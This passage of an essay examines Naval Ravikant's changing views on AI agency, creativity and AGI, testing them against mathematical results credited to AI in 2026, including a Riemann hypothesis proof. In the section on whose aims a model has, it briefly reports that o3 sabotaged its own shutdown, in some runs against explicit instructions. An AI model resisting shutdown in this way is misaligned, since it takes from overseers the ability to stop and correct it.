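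This argument works for dating and short-term trading, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not for a new drug, which helps a patient just as much when others have it too. Even in a contest, it assumes that everyone has the same AI. Yet Ravikant pays for the most advanced models and said that one that is right 92% of the time is worth almost infinitely more than one that is right 88% of the time. On a task with ten steps that all have to be right, the first model would succeed 43% of the time and the second 28%. He also admitted that early adopters have an edge. If two rivals' AIs do cancel out, they are evenly matched, but both could still be highly capable, like two grandmasters who always draw.

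### Whose aims does a model have?

Ravikant believes models have no desires, so he sees the danger in their users. He compared a malicious AI to a dog whose owner trained it to attack. "I don't really worry about unaligned AI," he said. "I worry about unaligned humans with AI." He argued that the market adds a kind of natural selection for usefulness, because people run an AI only if it is useful to them. He explained chatbots' flattery the same way, saying that most people want it.

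In May he described the danger more concretely in *‘Nothing Ever Happens’ Is Over*, another episode of the Naval podcast. AI had multiplied the number of people who can write software, and he feared it would also multiply the number who can make biological weapons. The same AIs might help design vaccines, but he thought regulation would slow the defenders more than the attackers.

Misuse is a real danger whether or not models have aims of their own, but there is less support for concluding that it is the only danger worth worrying about. Nobody had asked o3 to sabotage its own shutdown, and in some runs it did so against explicit instructions. Ravikant's appeal to selection doesn't settle the matter, because animals came to have desires through natural selection. It favored whatever helped them reproduce, including many traits that no breeder would have chosen.

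### From "they don't have agency" to "a lot of agency"

Ravikant had become much less certain about AGI than he was in 2019, when he ruled it out for our lifetimes. In the May episode he asked whether models would run out of data and stop improving or "go all the way to AGI", and answered "I don't know". He noted that people inside the leading labs had believed in it for quite a while. He said the AI he was seeing had "jagged intelligence", excellent at some things and poor at others that look no harder. He thought it was bad at reasoning across text, images and other kinds of input, and that it lacked a good world model, by which he meant something an agent uses to predict the results of its actions and correct itself when the prediction fails. He distinguished this from software that only generates scenery to walk around in. A July episode of the podcast also discussed whether AI would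 surpass human intelligence. Summify's *Riding AGI, AI Anxiety, Who Funded COVID, Defending Taiwan, and California Empire* reports an argument from that discussion that people will stay necessary because they want things, but it doesn't identify the speakers, so it isn't evidence that Ravikant had changed his mind again.

Ravikant changed his mind about agency. In February he said that AIs "don't have agency" and therefore "cannot do the entrepreneur's job", because extreme agency set entrepreneurs apart from everyone else in the economy. In the June episode he said that AI had first supplied basic intelligence and knowledge, and that "now agents provide a lot of agency". That left people to supply creativity and taste, plus enough agency to get started and keep going. When Hodak guessed that success would soon depend 70% on agency and 30% on intelligence, Ravikant put it at 99% intelligence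 and 1% agency, because the agents would take care of the rest.

His own work may explain the shift. After twenty years without writing code, he was constantly building software through agents. For one of his apps, he had set up a program that collects bug reports from testers, finds and fixes the faults in the background, and sends him a new version to try. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the cloud company Vercel, described something similar on a larger scale. When a measurement on Vercel's systems looks wrong, an agent investigates, decides whether to declare an incident and prepares a solution, but only the engineers can change the live system.

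The two statements are compatible if "agency" means different things in them. In February, Ravikant used it to mean having goals of one's own, and he has not said that AI now has them. In June, he meant the initiative to carry out a goal without someone directing each step. But he has still retreated from his claim about entrepreneurs, because much of their work takes this second kind of agency, and an agent can now do part of a job he had said it couldn't do at all.

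Taste may not remain something that models lack. Rauch said that models had recently begun to lay out several ways of doing a job, with the advantages of each, and to object when he picked an unsuitable database. Ravikant called such choices a matter of "taste and judgment", then added that one can ask the models which option to use and get a very good comparison. In February he had said that people with taste could now take their ideas straight into a product. Deciding what to build next is a large part of that taste, but by June he said that he sometimes told an agent to look through an app's logs and asked it, "What feature should I build next?"

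## 2026: mathematical discovery as a test of the creativity claim

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, some famous and many that few people had tried to solve. By early 2026, AI was solving some of the neglected ones. Nivi brought this up in the February episode of the Naval podcast because he expected people to take it as a sign that AI is creative. He thought the model already contained the solutions and only needed the right prompt to produce them.

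He had some reason to be suspicious. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions in published papers that the maintainer of the problem list didn't know about.

Ravikant partly agreed. He guessed that the parts of an answer might be scattered through the training data in several languages and branches of mathematics, and that the AI had put them together. He didn't consider this real creativity, which he defined as reaching an answer that nobody could have foreseen from the question and the known elements. He said a computer searching for such an answer would be guessing "till the end of time". He admitted that very few people are creative in this sense, and that even they rarely are.

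He expected AI to go through long lists of problems and solve the ones it could, which he called "a very limited form of creativity". A stronger form would be inventing new scientific theories that hold up. He thought AI was still far from this, but added, "I could be wrong." He doubted that more computing power would be enough without some breakthrough invention.

Nivi then explained that "embedded" meant that a mechanical process produces the answer, with the input completely determining the output, not that the answer was written down inside the model. Ravikant asked whether brains don't work the same way, since the firing of neurons is also a physical process. He mentioned some possible replies without settling on any: that brains rely on quantum effects, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, that cells do some of the computing, or that brains are also machines but run a different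 program.

His objection greatly weakens Nivi's point. If Deutsch is right that an ordinary computer could run a mind, that mind's best ideas would also come from following mechanical steps.

### The June debate with Max Hodak

Ravikant returned to creativity in the June episode of the Naval podcast, where he called Hodak an "AGI maximalist". Hodak said that people whose identity rests on being smart and creative were going to have a bad time. Ravikant disagreed, saying that creativity means stepping out of a system and doing something that wasn't imaginable within it. His example was the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, whose style stopped being surprising once AI imitations were everywhere.

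If creativity depends on surprise, the standard rises every time a machine meets it. A rising standard may be fair for art, where Ravikant also thinks the artist's intent matters. It works less well for mathematics, because a theorem is just as true no matter who proves it or how used to such proofs people have become.

Hodak expected to see "Move 37s all over the place". The phrase refers to a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol in which AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a 37th move that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from playing against itself. It estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. A system that starts from human examples can therefore go well beyond them, at least when the rules determine who has won.

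Hodak asked how an LLM could have a new idea without relying on randomness, and whether people can. Ravikant repeated his argument that people rule out most bad ideas without trying them. "Maybe AI is starting to do that at the edges," he said, referring to recent math problems, but he called mathematics "a very bounded domain". In 2019 he had dismissed AI's success at Go for a similar reason.

### Does Gödel's theorem set a limit for AI?

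Ravikant's main example in June was the logician Kurt Gödel. He imagined an AI trained to be perfect at mathematics within a formal system, and said that Gödel had stepped outside the system to break it. He didn't think an AI could do that.

A formal system has fixed axioms and mechanical rules. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, and each statement *B* in it is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". A computer can check such a list without understanding it.

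Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. He began by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 into primes recovers the formula. Proofs become numbers too, so "this list proves that formula" becomes a statement about two numbers that arithmetic can express.

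Gödel then constructed a statement about a particular number, which is the statement's own code. In effect, it reads, "This statement has no proof in the system." If the system proved it, it would be false. So if the system proves only true statements, this one has no proof and is therefore true.

Deutsch had used the same example in his earlier interview on the Naval podcast. He argued that a machine that knew only the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem, because the theorem involves going outside the system and explaining it. Those axioms cannot prove Gödel's special statement, but they are strong enough to prove the theorem, which says that if the system is consistent, it cannot prove the statement. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar, a doctoral student in Texas, had a computer check a complete formal proof of the theorem. Lawrence Paulson at Cambridge later did the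 same for Gödel's second theorem, which says that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

The limit applies to people too. They can't know that Gödel's statement is true unless they trust the system to be consistent, and a machine can make the same assumption by adding an axiom. Penrose argues from Gödel's work that brains must do something no computer can. Ravikant could not accept this conclusion and also keep Deutsch's theory that a computer could run any mind.

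The example still has some force as history because Shankar already knew what to prove, whereas Gödel had to think of asking what a system could prove about itself and then invent the encoding. No theorem of logic settles whether an AI could do something similar, so the evidence has to come from what AIs have done.

### What AI found in the autumn

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6, 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, the player colors a set of linked points, and each link matches every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. The conjecture is that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some coloring satisfies nearly every link from games where no coloring satisfies more than a small fraction. "NP-hard" means that a fast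 method for this problem would give fast methods for thousands of others that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The conjecture matters because it sets limits on approximation. Suppose someone wants to divide people into two groups to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible result, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

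Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He quoted her texts from that night on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. Proofs in this area use codes, which store information redundantly so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz said the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the usual ones, and called it "some alien craziness". She also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI, complained that many citations were irrelevant, and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

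Her judgment is good evidence of novelty because she knew the usual codes well. People were also making progress in the field. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set *n* switches so that they meet every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three given switch settings. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 switches. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis, every method must take at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. For every such *c*, the new algorithm takes fewer steps than that once *n* is large enough.

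OpenAI released its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26 with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also refuted the hypothesis. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

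This result is evidence against the idea that AI only repeats what people have written. Many papers had assumed the hypothesis was true and built on it, so following the literature would have led a model away from the answer.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. For example, the estimate for primes below a million is about 78,628, and the actual count is 78,498, an error of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to *x* is always less than √*x* · ln *x* / 8π once *x* reaches 2,657. At a million, that allows an error of about 550. Computers could confirm this limit for particular numbers, but nobody had been able to prove it for all of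 them.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. The proof derives from an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a similar hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

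Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to one where he hoped they would work for the primes. The substitute for repeated zeros came from a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that a sum over the numbers up to *X* needed a chain of about √*X* lifts, or 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

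He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier variant. Several separately written programs then checked the logic. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms.

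### Did the proof meet Deutsch's test?

Deutsch had told Ravikant and Hall that he would be wrong if the models proved the Riemann conjecture, and a model had now done so, with help. Forecasters hadn't expected a proof so soon either. Mowshowitz notes that estimates on Metaculus, a forecasting site, put a proof at about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July.

Deutsch chose the test himself, so the proof refutes at least his claim about arithmetic, though his wider view may still be correct. As of early December 2026, neither he nor Ravikant appears to have responded publicly to the autumn results, but their silence doesn't show what they now think.

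One defense of Ravikant's skepticism is that Alpöge guided the work. He chose the approach and recognized which setting mattered, and Claude might not have found the proof alone. The collaboration also fits Ravikant's view in June that people working with AI would do better than either alone, and that this would last longer than most people think. As an Anthropic employee, Alpöge has a reason to praise Claude, but he also had a strong reason to keep the credit, because he had dreamed of solving this problem since he was a student.

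But Deutsch's prediction also covered comparable results. The 3-SAT algorithm answered a central question in its field, and no person guided Claude to its core. So human guidance can't account for all of the autumn's results.

#### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede make a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof, so that anyone with enough training can check it without relying on another person's word. A long formal proof gives certainty without insight. Mathematicians had made similar points before the autumn. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the geometer Bill Thurston that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

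This is a loss for mathematicians, but it doesn't show that the machine lacked creativity. Ravikant's definition requires an answer to be unforeseeable, and an unreadable proof can meet that requirement. The objection is more useful to Deutsch, for whom creating knowledge means creating explanations. If nobody can follow the argument, people have learned that the hypothesis is true without learning why.

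But that may change quickly. By November 25, a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof was available, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that it is correct. If people come to understand the shorter proof, they will have learned an explanation that Claude helped create. That would also support Ravikant's February statement that AI won't discover anything people cannot understand.

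#### Who asks the questions?

Some critics say that AI has never posed a great question, though it has answered some. In *mathematics and compounding*, Davies (2026) calls finding new problems the hardest thing in mathematics and guesses that progress will slow to a human pace once AI has solved the interesting problems. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recounts hearing a colleague say that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a question to match the Riemann hypothesis.

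Häggström replied that people were moving the goalposts. He also pointed out that a question becomes famous only after mathematicians have spent years on it, and AI had been able to do independent research for less than a year, too little time for anyone to meet the colleague's standard. In September, Aaronson (2026) had already complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics dismiss each achievement and name another that would impress them.

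The charge is only partly fair to Ravikant. In February, months before these results, he had distinguished solving listed problems from inventing new scientific theories, and AI's success at the first doesn't show that it can do the second. But he had also defined creativity as reaching an unforeseeable answer that a computer could search for until the end of time without finding. The new code in the Unique Games proof and the 3-SAT algorithm come close to meeting that definition, and to reject them just because they are mathematics, he would have to add a condition he didn't state.

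### What would count against "it was embedded"?

No computer output could disprove the claim if "embedded" is used in Nivi's sense. Any such output comes from running a program on some input, so even a machine that discovered a new law of physics would only have carried out its program. The claim can be tested only if "embedded" means something narrower, such as that the training data contained all the important ideas and the model only combined them.

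The Riemann proof partly fits even this version, because Stepanov's argument and theta lifts had been around for about half a century. Yet experts had access to both all that time without finding the proof. An answer can be made largely of known parts and still be very hard to foresee, as Darwin's theory was.

How people choose the problems also matters. If an AI tries a thousand problems and solves twenty, those may have been the easy ones, as Ravikant suspected. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, on this point. Yudkowsky says that one could reasonably suspect earlier famous problems had happened to be easy for AI, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

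Two companies sometimes reached the same result at nearly the same time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. The conjecture is that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a quantity whose formula differs from that of the much easier determinant only in its plus and minus signs. The coincidence may suggest that the answer was waiting in the shared literature, but it doesn't rule out creativity, since Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are both considered creative even though they arrived at natural selection independently.

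A stricter test would be to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1905 might be asked to explain the puzzling experiments on the speed of light. If it came up with special relativity, it could not have copied the answer from its training text, and it would have produced the kind of scientific theory Ravikant said AI was nowhere near inventing. A failure would prove less, because far less text survives from before 1905 than today's models are trained on.
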